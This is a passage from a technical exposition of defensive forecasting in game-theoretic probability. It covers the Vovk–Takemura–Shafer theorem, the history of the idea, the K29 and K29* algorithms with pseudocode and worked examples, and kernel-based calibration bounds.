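At the start of round $n$, after Reality has announced the object, the forecast $p$ is the only unknown that affects Skeptic's stake, so the stake is a function $S_n(p)$. For the 42 accounts just described, this function is continuous because it is a finite sum of continuous functions. Vovk and colleagues change the order of play so that Skeptic reveals the function before the forecast is made.

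1. Reality announces the object $x_n$.
2. Skeptic announces a continuous function $S_n$, which gives his stake for every possible forecast.
3. Forecaster announces $p_n$.
4. Reality announces the outcome $y_n$.
5. Skeptic's capital becomes $K_n=K_{n-1}+S_n(p_n)(y_n-p_n)$.

Their theorem is that Forecaster has a strategy that ensures $K_0\ge K_1\ge K_2\ge\cdots$, whatever Skeptic and Reality do. The proof gives the strategy.

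- If $S_n(p)=0$ for some $p$, Forecaster announces that $p$. Skeptic's stake is then zero, and his capital doesn't change.
- If $S_n$ is positive everywhere, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic is buying tickets at a price of 1 that pay at most 1, so he cannot gain.
- If $S_n$ is negative everywhere, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic is selling tickets for nothing, so again he cannot gain.

A continuous function on an interval cannot change sign without passing through zero, so one of these cases always applies. The argument doesn't use the rule that Skeptic must stay out of debt.

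For the calibration test, the theorem allows us to set $C=1$. Skeptic's total never exceeds his starting capital, so none of his 42 accounts can have grown more than 42-fold. At a level that Forecaster has used on the equivalent of 1,000 days, the bias in either direction is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln 42}{0.1\times 1000}+0.1\approx 0.137 .$$

This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes. A forecaster who announced the true probabilities could not guarantee it, because Skeptic would sometimes make money by luck.

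To apply the rule to the opening example of rain forecasts, suppose a forecaster who has not been using it has said 0.6 on 40 days, of which 30 were wet, and 0.8 on 50 days, of which 35 were wet. Skeptic uses two triangular test functions, centred at 0.6 and 0.8, each reaching zero at a distance of 0.2 from its centre. He has four equal accounts and sets $\epsilon=0.1$.

At the level 0.6, the account used to bet on rain has grown to 1.75 times its starting value, and the account used to bet against rain has shrunk to 0.53 times its starting value. At 0.8, the factors are 0.57 and 1.56. Adding up the four bets gives a stake of about 0.031 on rain if today's forecast is 0.6 and about 0.025 against rain if it is 0.8. The stake changes linearly between the two levels and crosses zero near 0.71, so Forecaster can announce 0.71.

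Forecaster has other safe forecasts, such as 0.2. Both test functions are zero below 0.4, so Skeptic would stake nothing on it. Perdomo and Recht use a variant of the rule that checks the ends of the interval first. It announces 1 if $S_n(1)\ge0$, otherwise announces 0 if $S_n(0)\le0$, and searches for a root only if neither condition holds. Here $S_n(1)=0$, so their rule would give a forecast of 1.

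All three answers keep Skeptic from gaining today, and the theorem doesn't rank them. The ambiguity arises because the test functions leave parts of the interval uncovered or untried. If Skeptic used bell-shaped functions of equal width, which never reach zero, his stake would be nonzero almost everywhere, and in this example only one root would remain.

### When the law is too weak

Suppose Forecaster defends only against the first strategy, which tests whether his forecasts are too low on average. Skeptic's stake $\epsilon K_{n-1}$ is positive whatever the forecast, so Forecaster announces 1 every day, which is never too low but is useless as a forecast.

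Testing for errors in both directions doesn't help much, because the stake still doesn't depend on today's forecast. Forecaster therefore chooses 0 or 1 unless the two accounts are exactly equal. When $\epsilon$ is very small, he announces 1 if the number of wet days so far exceeds the sum of his forecasts and 0 if it is smaller.

With a suitable choice of forecast when the record is balanced, this method predicts that today's weather will repeat yesterday's. In Vovk's version, Forecaster says 0.5 on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome, 0 or 1. All the terms in $\sum(y_i-p_i)$ cancel except the first forecast and the last outcome, so the total error is always 1/2 in size. By contrast, someone who correctly says 0.5 for each of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will typically miss the total by about 50. Perdomo and Recht point out that no forecaster can guarantee an average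 error below $1/(2T)$ after $T$ rounds, because the last outcome comes after the last forecast. Repeating yesterday's weather achieves this bound, so it is the best possible method by this criterion.

Vovk comments that Forecaster "performs his task too well". He satisfies the law as stated, but not in a way that gives the forecasts anyone wanted. On the coin tosses, tails would follow about half of his forecasts of certain heads. A Skeptic whose test function picks out forecasts near 1 would quickly get rich against him. Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the strategies for Skeptic that are put into it.

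### Why Skeptic must announce first

In the original game, Skeptic saw the forecast before choosing his stake. Now Forecaster sees Skeptic's whole function before choosing the forecast. If Skeptic follows a fixed strategy, he bets the same amount at $p_n$ whether or not he reveals the strategy beforehand, because it already determines his stake for each possible forecast.

Vovk and Shafer justify the order of play by noting that Skeptic can mix all the tests of interest into one strategy. Forecaster then has only one strategy to beat, and he knows which one from Skeptic's announcement. Skeptic announces his function one round at a time, so he can react to any news that arrives between rounds. Shafer notes that this makes the theorem stronger than a version in which Skeptic must reveal everything at the start.

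Knowing Skeptic's rule in advance does not always protect Forecaster. If Reality sends rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, a Skeptic who bets on rain below 0.5 and against it otherwise wins every round. His stake jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero, so Forecaster has no safe forecast. Forecaster always has one if the stake varies continuously with the forecast.

Because the forecaster prepared for an announced test, his forecasts are safe only against that test. A second inspector who arrives later with a different one may still get rich by betting against them. The forecaster who repeats yesterday's weather has the same problem.

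### Dawid's sequence against a continuous test

Every deterministic forecaster fails a sharp test of calibration on Dawid's sequence, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The theorem gives a deterministic forecaster who passes every continuous test. We can see why these results are compatible by playing Dawid's sequence against the defensive forecaster.

In the example with 42 accounts, the test function centred at 0.4 covers forecasts between 0.35 and 0.45. It rains after every one of these forecasts, so the bias there is at least 0.55. But Forecaster's choices guarantee that the bias is at most $\ln 42/(0.1\,W)+0.1$, where $W$ is the weighted number of days with forecasts in this range. $W$ therefore can't exceed 83, however long the game lasts.

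A similar limit applies at every other level away from 0.5, so Forecaster must eventually leave all of them, and his forecasts move towards 0.5. He cannot stay at exactly 0.5, because Reality would then keep every day dry, and the accounts that bet against rain near 0.5 would grow. He must therefore also forecast slightly below 0.5, and it rains each time he does.

Vovk and colleagues conclude that the forecasts converge to 0.5 if Skeptic's test functions are arbitrarily narrow around every point. It still rains after every forecast below 0.5 and after no others, so a test that separates the two groups exactly shows that the forecasts are badly miscalibrated. But any continuous test function gives almost the same weight to 0.4999 and 0.5001, so it averages wet days with dry ones, and the resulting frequency is near 0.5. Someone who can measure the forecasts only with finite precision cannot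 tell which side of 0.5 they are on, so they cannot detect the bias either.

### Is continuity a reasonable demand?

In the same 2006 lecture, Vovk jokingly called continuity a "cheat", along with randomisation. One defence of assuming continuity is that the strategies studied so far for the laws of probability satisfy it. The strong-law strategy stakes $\epsilon K_{n-1}$, which doesn't depend on today's forecast and so is continuous in it. Shafer and Vovk's strategies for the other classical limit theorems are also continuous, and Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability leads to a continuous strategy. The known examples support this conjecture, but a proof would first need a precise definition of "natural".

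Vovk and Shafer's other argument is that a discontinuous strategy "cannot really be implemented" because computable functions of real numbers are always continuous, a principle Vovk attributes to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Suppose Skeptic receives the forecast as an endless decimal, one digit at a time. If it begins 0.4999..., he may have to wait forever to learn whether it is below 0.5, because it equals 0.5 if the nines never end and is smaller if they do. He therefore cannot always compute a stake that jumps at 0.5, even approximately.

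This is correct for ideal real numbers but less convincing for published forecasts, which have only a few digits. Anyone can check whether 0.49 is below 0.50. Suppose a weather service rounds its defensive forecasts to two decimals before publishing them. Reality can then choose rain whenever the published number is 0.49 or less and a dry day whenever it is 0.50 or more. The published forecasts then fail as in Dawid's example, even though the unrounded ones pass every continuous test that Forecaster prepared for. The service can avoid this by rounding at random, so that Reality cannot foresee the last digit.

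Ordinary checks of calibration are also discontinuous. They usually divide the forecasts into intervals and compare the average forecast in each interval with the frequency of the event. Vovk and Shafer translate a version with four intervals into a betting strategy. Skeptic divides his capital among four copies of the strong-law strategy, each of which bets only when the forecast falls in its own interval. His total stake can jump when the forecast crosses 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and he becomes rich against any deterministic forecaster if the outcomes follow Dawid's sequence.

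For many purposes, this test differs little from a continuous one. A continuous test function can approximate an interval as closely as we like by falling from 1 to 0 over a very short distance at each end. The two tests then differ only for forecasts very close to a boundary, and there is no reason for outcomes such as rain to depend on which side of the boundary those forecasts fall.

The difference matters when people act on a sharp threshold. Suppose a council salts a road whenever the published probability of ice is at least 50%. If salting always works and the unsalted road always freezes, ice appears exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The council has produced Dawid's sequence without trying to make the forecasts fail.

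### Who found the theorem

Levin gave the oldest version in his 1976 paper *Uniform tests of randomness*. He considered tests that measure how badly a sequence disagrees with a probability distribution, and required the result to vary in a suitably continuous way with the distribution. He proved that for any such test, some distribution passes on every sequence. A defensive forecast does the same for a single day, because Skeptic cannot profit from it whether it rains or stays dry.

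Levin wasn't writing about forecasting, and the connection became clear only later. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) writes that Levin had "essentially introduced" the continuous form of the method and had stated its main theorem in different terms. Vovk notes that Levin's result did not include computability. Vovk's proof, which follows Péter Gács's detailed 2005 account, covers any finite number of outcomes and some cases beyond that, while the argument from the sign of $S_n$ works only for two outcomes.

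In 2004, Kakade and Foster reached the same idea from the study of calibration, in *Deterministic calibration and Nash equilibrium*. They showed that a forecaster who doesn't randomise can be calibrated if the test functions are continuous, and that very little randomisation is enough to pass the sharp test.

The Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group first posted the paper by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer in September 2004, and it appeared in the proceedings of a January 2005 workshop on artificial intelligence and statistics. The three cite Kakade and Foster's work and call their own approach similar, but they add the betting formulation. Their theorem applies to any continuous strategy for Skeptic, whether or not it tests calibration, and it holds on every round, whereas Kakade and Foster's guarantees hold only in the limit. In a 2007 paper, Vovk says that both groups rediscovered Levin's idea.

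The three authors present the theorem as common work in their joint paper. The clearest evidence of Takemura's own part is in the slides for Vovk's 2006 Tokyo lecture, where Vovk headed the theorem for two outcomes "Theorem 1 (Takemura)". It is reasonable to credit Takemura with that theorem because Vovk did. Vovk and Shafer also thank Takemura, in their 2005 paper on randomised forecasting, for pointing out "some awkward aspects of an earlier version", but they don't say which aspects. Neither source shows who contributed the other parts of the joint paper, such as the choice of betting strategies or the forecasting algorithm derived from them.

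## Computing the forecasts with the K29 algorithm

Vovk and colleagues gave the name K29 to the forecasting algorithm in their joint paper. Vovk explains in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* that its main properties follow easily from Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. K29 is a simplified form of the calibration strategy with 42 accounts. To use that strategy directly, a forecaster would have to choose $\epsilon$, pick a set of test functions and update two accounts for each function after every outcome. K29 replaces the accounts with a single sum over the past record.

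### From many accounts to one sum

Leave the objects aside for the moment. Apart from a constant for the starting capital, the account that uses the test function $I_j$ to bet on rain stakes

$$\epsilon I_j(p)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(1+\epsilon I_j(p_i)(y_i-p_i)\bigr)$$

on round $n$, and the stake of the matching account that bets against rain has $-\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$.

In trials, Vovk and colleagues noticed that the quality of the forecasts hardly depended on $\epsilon$, provided it was not too large, so they let it go to zero. When $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $1/n^2$, the product is very close to $1+\epsilon D_j$, where $D_j$ is the sum of all past errors (outcome minus forecast), each multiplied by the weight that $I_j$ gives to its forecast. The two stakes are then approximately

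$$\pm\,\epsilon I_j(p)+\epsilon^2 D_j\,I_j(p).$$

When we add them, the first terms cancel and the second terms double. Forecaster needs to know only where the total stake is zero and what sign it has elsewhere, so he can divide by $2\epsilon^2$ without changing his forecast. Summing over the test functions and collecting the terms that belong to each past round gives

$$S_n(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}K(p,p_i)(y_i-p_i),\qquad K(p,p')=\sum_j I_j(p)I_j(p').$$

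The function $K$ is a kernel, which measures how similar two forecasts are. Here it is large when some test function gives substantial weight to both.

The simplification barely changes the forecast for the earlier rain record. The errors in that record add up to $+6$ on the days with a forecast of 0.6 and to $-5$ on the days with a forecast of 0.8. With the same two triangular test functions, the accounts with $\epsilon=0.1$ gave a forecast of 0.710, and the new formula gives 0.709.

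Skeptic's new stake $S_n$ can put him into debt, so his capital no longer measures evidence. But the theorem that he cannot profit still holds for the new $S_n$, because it doesn't depend on the rule against debt.

For the test functions, Vovk and colleagues took Gaussian bells with standard deviation $\sigma$, spaced densely and evenly between 0 and 1. The sum over bells then becomes an integral over their centres $t$. Since

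$$(t-p)^2+(t-p')^2=2\Bigl(t-\frac{p+p'}{2}\Bigr)^2+\frac{(p-p')^2}{2},$$

integrating over the whole line leaves, up to a constant,

$$K(p,p')=\exp\left(-\frac{(p-p')^2}{4\sigma^2}\right).$$

This kernel equals 1 when the forecasts are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The integral should strictly run only from 0 to 1, so the approximation is rough near the two ends, but the Gaussian function is itself a valid kernel, so the theorem applies to it directly. Machine-learning libraries usually have $2\sigma^2$ in the denominator, so a width of 0.01 here corresponds to about 0.014 in those libraries.

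### Reading the formula

With objects, the kernel compares forecast-object pairs:

$$S_n(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}K\bigl((p,x_n),(p_i,x_i)\bigr)(y_i-p_i).$$

Each past round contributes its error, $y_i-p_i$, to a sum, weighted by how similar that round would be to today if today's forecast were $p$. A positive sum means forecasts on such rounds have been too low, and a negative sum means they have been too high. Forecaster looks for a $p$ at which the weighted errors cancel. Vovk describes this as choosing the forecast so that past forecasts were unbiased on rounds similar to today's. Shafer describes it more simply as announcing the probability at which calibration has been best so far.

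One easy way to build such a kernel is to multiply a kernel for forecasts by a kernel for objects. Suppose the air pressure this morning is 990 hectopascals and Forecaster is considering 0.7. A past day with a forecast of 0.69 and a pressure of 991 gets almost full weight, while a past day with the same forecast but a pressure of 1,030 gets very little. As Forecaster tries different values of $p$, the similarity of the forecasts changes but the similarity of the pressures stays fixed.

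If it rained on every low-pressure day that had a forecast of 0.5, then $S_n$ is positive near 0.5 on the next low-pressure day. Forecaster therefore raises his forecast until it reaches a level where earlier forecasts were too high, or to 1 if there is no such level. The formula does this without estimating the frequency of rain directly.

### The algorithm line by line

Before the first round, Forecaster chooses a number of bisection steps $m$ and a kernel that is continuous in $p$. Round $n$ then runs as follows.

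```
read x_n
if n = 1:
    p_n = 0.5
else:
    a = 0, b = 1
    repeat m times:
        p = (a + b) / 2
        S = sum over i < n of K((p, x_n), (p_i, x_i)) * e_i
        if S > 0:  a = p
        else:      b = p
    p_n = (a + b) / 2
announce p_n
read y_n
store p_n, x_n and the error e_n = y_n - p_n
```

Each step of the inner loop halves the interval that contains the forecast. Once $a$ has moved away from 0, $S_n(a)$ is positive, and once $b$ has moved away from 1, $S_n(b)$ is zero or negative. The interval therefore shrinks to a point where $S_n$ passes from positive to negative, or to one of the ends. If $S_n$ is positive everywhere, $a$ moves at every step and the forecast approaches 1, as the theorem requires, so Vovk and colleagues did not need to compute $S_n(0)$ or $S_n(1)$. A program that checks the ends first, like Perdomo and Recht's, can output exactly 0 or 1, but it may give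 a different safe forecast when there are several.

The first round needs its own line because there are no past errors to add up, so $S_1$ is zero for every $p$ and any forecast is safe. The loop would discard the right half of the interval each time and end at about 0.0005 after ten steps, which is an odd forecast to make with no data.

### A worked example

When $K(p,p')=1+pp'$ and there are no objects, the sum has the form $S_n(p)=A+Bp$, where $A$ is the sum of the past errors and $B$ is the sum of the past errors, each multiplied by its forecast. In this example, Forecaster starts at 0.5, and the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.

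| Round | $S_n(p)$ | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0$ | 0.5 | 1 | $0.5$ |
| 2 | $0.5+0.25p$ | 1 | 0 | $-1$ |
| 3 | $-0.5-0.75p$ | 0 | 1 | $1$ |
| 4 | $0.5-0.75p$ | 2/3 | 1 | $1/3$ |
| 5 | $5/6-(19/36)p$ | 1 | 0 | $-1$ |

After the first round, the error is 0.5 at a forecast of 0.5, so $A=0.5$ and $B=0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The line is positive for every probability, so Forecaster announces 1. It stays dry, and the error of $-1$ at a forecast of 1 lowers both $A$ and $B$ by 1. The line is now negative for every probability, so Forecaster announces 0. On the fourth round, $S_4$ falls from 0.5 at probability 0 to $-0.25$ at probability 1. It crosses zero at 2/3, which Forecaster announces. The line for the fifth round crosses zero only at about 1.58, so it is positive for every probability and Forecaster announces 1 again.

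Forecaster was certain three times and wrong each time, yet his average forecast, 0.63, is close to the frequency of 1s, 0.6. This kernel lies between 1 and 2 for every pair of forecasts, which makes it too coarse to distinguish one part of the interval from another. An error at 0.5 gets nearly as much weight in evaluating a forecast of 0 or 1 as in evaluating another forecast of 0.5. Forecaster controls two overall totals, $A$ and $B$, and neither measures whether forecasts near 1 in particular have been right.

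With the Gaussian kernel and $\sigma=0.01$, the same outcomes give forecasts of about 0.5, 1, 0.75, 0.87 and 0.93. The second forecast is still 1 because the record contains only one error, which is positive, and a finer kernel does not make up for having so little data. On the third round, the negative error at 1 counts only near 1 and the positive error from rain at 0.5 counts only near 0.5, so Forecaster chooses a value between them instead of jumping to 0.

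Vovk later modified the algorithm in a way that also calms the early forecasts. His variant, K29*, adds the term

$$\tfrac12 K\bigl((p,x_n),(p,x_n)\bigr)(1-2p)$$

to $S_n(p)$. The term is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so it pulls the forecast towards 0.5. With the coarse kernel and the same five outcomes, K29* gives about 0.5, 0.90, 0.06, 0.65 and 0.87. The forecasts still swing widely, but Forecaster is never certain. The opening forecast of 0.5 now comes out of the formula without a special rule. The pull also has a mathematical purpose, since it leads to a tighter error bound. In exchange, Vovk asks for slightly more of the kernel, which must be continuous in the two forecasts jointly rather than in each one separately.

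The name K29 can refer to two different formulas, so it helps to check which one each program uses before comparing results. *K 29*, a wiki page from Royal Holloway, Vovk's university, gives the formula with the additional term and explains that the algorithm once called K29* is now called K29. Below, K29 means the version without the additional term.

### The first experiments

Vovk and colleagues tried K29 on 1,000 random bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5. They used the Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=0.01$ and ten bisection steps, and compared the forecasts with those of Laplace's rule of succession. The two series of forecasts were almost indistinguishable. This is a good result for K29, because Laplace's rule is designed for independent bits with a constant probability, and K29 doesn't assume either property.

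They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. Laplace's rule reacts slowly because it gives every past bit the same weight. With about 500 ones in the first 1,000 bits, its forecast falls only to about 0.25 by the end of the zeros and climbs back to about 0.5 by the end of the ones. The K29 forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts started to rise towards 1 but paused near 0.5, "as if expecting the process to reverse", as the paper puts it.

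The formula explains the speed. When the forecast is already close to 0, another 0 produces almost no error, so hundreds of successful forecasts add very little to the sum, and a few surprises can outweigh them. The pause probably occurred because the record still contained forecasts around 0.5 that had proved too high, some from the random bits and some from the start of the 0s. The 1s had to offset those errors before $S_n$ could become positive near 0.5 and let the forecast continue upwards.

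The experiment was a single run with one random seed, reported as a graph without scores. It used a sequence on which Laplace's rule was bound to do badly, and it didn't include any method built for changing probabilities. It illustrates how K29 behaves but gives no reason to prefer K29 to other adaptive forecasters.

Vovk's first benchmark study, *Experiments with the K29 algorithm*, dates from October 2004. The Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group lists it as Working Paper 9 and describes the data only as "a popular benchmark data set". The joint paper cites it to support the statement that K29 performs well. Neither the list nor the joint paper names the data set or gives a score, so that statement gives little evidence of the algorithm's accuracy.

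### What a forecast costs

Computing $S_n(p)$ for one value of $p$ takes $n-1$ kernel evaluations, one for each past round, and the program repeats this at every bisection step. With ten steps, the thousandth forecast takes 9,990 kernel evaluations, and the first thousand forecasts take about five million in total. The total grows with the square of the number of rounds, so a million rounds would take about five trillion. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise gives the time for round $t$ as $t$ kernel evaluations, apart from logarithmic factors. It describes K29 as free of hyperparameters, which is true in the sense that there is no $\epsilon$ or learning rate to tune, but Forecaster must still choose the kernel and, if it is Gaussian, its width.

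The cost stops growing if the kernel comes from a finite feature vector. Suppose

$$K\bigl((p,x),(p',x')\bigr)=\Phi(p,x)\cdot\Phi(p',x'),$$

where $\Phi$ lists $d$ numerical features of a forecast-object pair. Forecaster can then keep the running total

$$V_{n-1}=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Phi(p_i,x_i)(y_i-p_i)$$

and compute $S_n(p)=\Phi(p,x_n)\cdot V_{n-1}$. As Perdomo and Recht point out, each evaluation takes time proportional to $d$, however long the record is. The worked example is a case of this, with $\Phi(p)=(1,p)$ and a running total consisting of $A$ and $B$. After each outcome, Forecaster updates two numbers and can discard the rest of the record.

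The Gaussian kernel has no finite feature vector, but the program can still reduce the computation in two ways without changing the forecasts. If the kernel is a product, the similarity between today's object and each past object doesn't depend on $p$, so the program can compute it once per round instead of once per bisection step. If there are no objects, ten bisection steps can produce only 1,024 different forecasts, so the program can store the total error for each one and evaluate $S_n$ with at most 1,024 terms.

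### How precise the root must be

A computer usually finds a root only approximately. If $S_n(p_n)$ is not exactly zero, Skeptic can gain up to $|S_n(p_n)|$ on that round. Perdomo and Recht say it is enough to keep $|S_n(p_n)|$ below one divided by a polynomial in the number of rounds, and refer to Dwork and colleagues (2025) for the details. The average error then still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. With a tolerance of $1/n^2$, for example, these gains add up to less than 1.65 over an endless game. Even a small constant tolerance would preserve the rate and worsen only the constant in front of it.

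Bisection controls the error in $p$, but the tolerance applies to $S_n$, so the number of steps needed depends on how steep $S_n$ is. Perdomo and Recht leave out this steepness when they count about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. With the Gaussian kernel and $\sigma=0.01$, a single past round can give $S_n$ a slope of up to 43, and the slopes from many rounds may add together. In the worst case, Forecaster needs 25 steps to guarantee $|S_n(p_n)|\le 1/n$ on round 1,000, and 45 steps on round one million. The ten steps in the 2005 experiment locate $p$ to within about 0.0005, which is precise enough for a graph, but a fixed number of steps cannot keep meeting the tolerance as it shrinks and the record grows. Each further step halves the uncertainty, so the number of steps needs to grow only logarithmically with $n$.

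### Faults and their symptoms

A program can test each forecast before the outcome arrives by checking that Skeptic's gain would be zero or negative, up to the tolerance, whichever outcome occurs. The gain would be $S_n(p_n)(1-p_n)$ if the outcome is 1 and $-S_n(p_n)p_n$ if it is 0. This test catches most of the following faults.

- The kernel is discontinuous in $p$. Suppose a programmer sets $K=1$ when two forecasts fall in the same tenth of the interval and $K=0$ otherwise. $S_n(p)$ is then the total error in the tenth that contains $p$, and it jumps at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Bisection closes in on a jump instead of a root, so the forecasts gather at the boundaries and the test fails there. Jumps as the object changes do no harm.

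- The program confuses the ends and announces 0 when $S_n$ is positive everywhere. In the worked example, the second forecast would be 0 instead of 1. If it then rained every day, each error would push $S_n$ higher and the forecast would stay at 0. The test fails on the first such round.

- The program stores $p_i-y_i$ instead of $y_i-p_i$. A run of wet days again drives the forecasts to 0, but this time the test passes, because it uses the same reversed $S_n$. A better check is to give the program ten 1s in a row and see whether the forecasts approach 1.

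- $S_n$ has several roots. With a narrow kernel, equal errors of alternating sign at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 produce roots near 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All of them are safe, so the test passes, but two correct programs can give very different forecasts from the same record. The forecasts may also jump from one round to the next when a root disappears. Results are reproducible only if the programmer fixes the rule for choosing a root and reports it along with the kernel.

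- The search stops only when $|S_n(p)|$ is small. If $S_n$ has no root, this never happens and the program runs forever. A limit on the number of steps prevents this, and so does checking the ends first.

- The kernel value is too small for the computer to represent. With $\sigma=0.01$, standard double-precision arithmetic rounds the Gaussian kernel to zero when two forecasts are more than about 0.55 apart, and bisection then moves left as if $S_n$ were not positive. For instance, a program that opens with 0.0005 and observes a 1 should forecast nearly 1 next, but it stops at about 0.55. The test misses the fault because the computed $S_n$ is practically zero there. A wider kernel avoids the problem, as does adding a small positive constant to the kernel, which gives distant errors a little weight.

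## Choosing a kernel for calibration and resolution

K29 leaves Forecaster only one real choice, the kernel. The kernel determines which test functions his forecasts will pass and how much bias each function could still reveal after a given number of rounds. Forecaster can work out both in advance from a test function's norm, which grows with the function's roughness.

### Feature vectors and norms

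In the worked example with the feature vector $(1,p)$, Forecaster kept only $A$, the sum of the errors, and $B$, the sum of the errors multiplied by their forecasts. Those totals decide the result of every test function whose graph is a straight line. If $f(p)=a+bp$, then

$$\sum_n f(p_n)(y_n-p_n)=aA+bB .$$

When $A$ and $B$ are small, this sum can be large only if $a$ or $b$ is large. The norm of $f$, $\|f\|=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, measures the size of $a$ and $b$ together as the length of the vector $(a,b)$.

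This also works for any list of features $\Phi(p,x)$. The test functions are the combinations $f(p,x)=v\cdot\Phi(p,x)$, and the norm of $f$ is the length of $v$. If several vectors $v$ give the same function, the norm is the length of the shortest one. But a finite list of features cannot test every part of the interval at every scale. For that we need a Hilbert space, where vectors may have infinitely many coordinates but lengths and inner products behave as in ordinary geometry.

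A reproducing kernel Hilbert space is a Hilbert space of functions in which functions close in norm are also close in value at every point. For each point $z=(p,x)$, the space then contains a function $\Phi(z)$ whose inner product with any $f$ in the space equals $f(z)$. This function is the feature vector of $z$, and the kernel is $K(z,z')=\langle\Phi(z),\Phi(z')\rangle$.

A programmer usually starts from the kernel instead. As Vovk explains, a symmetric function $K$ belongs to exactly one such space if

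$$\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\lambda_jK(z_i,z_j)\ge 0$$

for all points $z_i$ and all numbers $\lambda_i$. The condition means that no combination of feature vectors has a negative squared length. A home-made measure of similarity may look sensible and still violate it, and then the guarantees below don't apply.

### The K29 bound

Write $e_n=y_n-p_n$ for the error on round $n$, and $\kappa_n$ for the kernel of that round's forecast-object pair with itself. Let $V_n$ be the sum of the feature vectors of the first $n$ rounds, each multiplied by its error. Expanding the square of its length gives

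$$\|V_n\|^2=\|V_{n-1}\|^2+2e_nS_n(p_n)+e_n^2\kappa_n ,$$

because the inner product of today's feature vector with $V_{n-1}$ is the sum $S_n(p_n)$ that K29 computes. The middle term is twice Skeptic's gain on the round. K29 chooses $p_n$ so that this gain is zero or negative whatever the outcome, so only the last term can make the length grow. After $N$ rounds,

$$\|V_N\|^2\le\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_n^2\kappa_n .$$

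For a test function $f=v\cdot\Phi$, the weighted errors add up to $v\cdot V_N$. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

$$\Bigl|\sum_{n=1}^{N}f(p_n,x_n)(y_n-p_n)\Bigr|\le\|f\|\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-p_n)^2\,\kappa_n}.$$

We can check this on the worked example. After five rounds $A=-1/6$ and $B=-55/36$, so the squared length of $V_5$ is about 2.36, which is less than the sum under the root, about 5.47.

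If $\kappa_n$ never exceeds $c^2$, the right side is at most $c\|f\|\sqrt N$. The average weighted error therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. A single run of the algorithm gives this guarantee for every function in the space, so Forecaster doesn't have to list the test functions.

In Kolmogorov's 1929 proof, which Perdomo and Recht reproduce, the squared deviation of a random sum also expands into squares and cross terms, and the cross terms average to zero. K29 instead picks each forecast so that the cross term cannot be positive.

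### How K29* halves the bound

K29* adds $\tfrac12(1-2p)K((p,x_n),(p,x_n))$ to $S_n(p)$. The reason is an identity that holds for both possible outcomes:

$$(y-p)^2=p(1-p)+(1-2p)(y-p).$$

If $y=1$, both sides equal $(1-p)^2$, and if $y=0$, both equal $p^2$. Write $S^*_n$ for the sum with the added term. Substituting the identity into the expansion of the square gives

$$\|V_n\|^2=\|V_{n-1}\|^2+2e_nS^*_n(p_n)+p_n(1-p_n)\kappa_n .$$

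K29* chooses $p_n$ so that the middle term is zero or negative. The bound is therefore the same as before, except that $p_n(1-p_n)$ replaces the squared error:

$$\Bigl|\sum_{n=1}^{N}f(p_n,x_n)(y_n-p_n)\Bigr|\le\|f\|\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n(1-p_n)\,\kappa_n}\le\tfrac12\,c\,\|f\|\sqrt N .$$

The factor of one half arises because $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, whereas a squared error can be as large as 1.

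This improves the worst case but not necessarily the typical one. If it rains on half of the days with a forecast of 0.5, every squared error is 0.25, and the two bounds agree. They differ when unlikely outcomes keep happening. A forecast of 0.05 contributes 0.0475 to the K29* bound whether or not it rains, but it contributes 0.9025 to the K29 bound if it rains.

### What no forecaster can improve

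The same equation yields a lower bound. Suppose Reality computes $S^*_n(p_n)$ after seeing the forecast and sends rain if it is positive and a dry day otherwise. The middle term is then never negative, so whatever Forecaster does,

$$\|V_N\|^2\ge\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n(1-p_n)\kappa_n .$$

Vovk proved this by a geometrical argument about triangles in the Hilbert space. It follows that for every $N$, some function in the space has a weighted error at least as large as the K29* bound. One such function is

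$$f(p,x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}e_nK\bigl((p,x),(p_n,x_n)\bigr),$$

which is the sum that K29 would use on the next round.

So no other algorithm can improve the inequality for all functions in the space at once. But the worst function depends on the outcomes and may change from round to round. A forecaster can sometimes do far better for a function fixed in advance. For example, if $f$ is the constant 1, forecasting 1/2 in the first round and the previous outcome in every later round keeps the total error at 1/2 in absolute value.

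### A kernel with explicit constants

Vovk's main example is the Fermi–Sobolev space. Ignoring the objects for now, it consists of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with the norm

$$\|f\|^2=\Bigl(\int_0^1f(t)\,dt\Bigr)^2+\int_0^1f'(t)^2\,dt .$$

The first term is the square of the function's average, and the second grows with its steepness. The kernel, which Vovk takes from Peter Craven and Grace Wahba's 1979 work on smoothing noisy data, is

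$$K(p,p')=\tfrac12\min(p,p')^2+\tfrac12\min(1-p,1-p')^2+\tfrac56 .$$

Its largest value is 4/3, at $p=p'=0$ and at $p=p'=1$. Since $\tfrac12\sqrt{4/3}=1/\sqrt3$, K29* guarantees that the weighted errors add up to at most $\|f\|\sqrt{N/3}$.

A triangular test function that equals 1 at 0.3 and falls to zero at 0.2 and 0.4 tests calibration near 0.3. Its average from 0 to 1 is 0.1, and its slope has absolute value 10 between 0.2 and 0.4. The squared norm is $0.01+20=20.01$, so the norm is about 4.47. After 10,000 rounds, the errors weighted by this function add up to at most 258. With K29, the bound would be 517.

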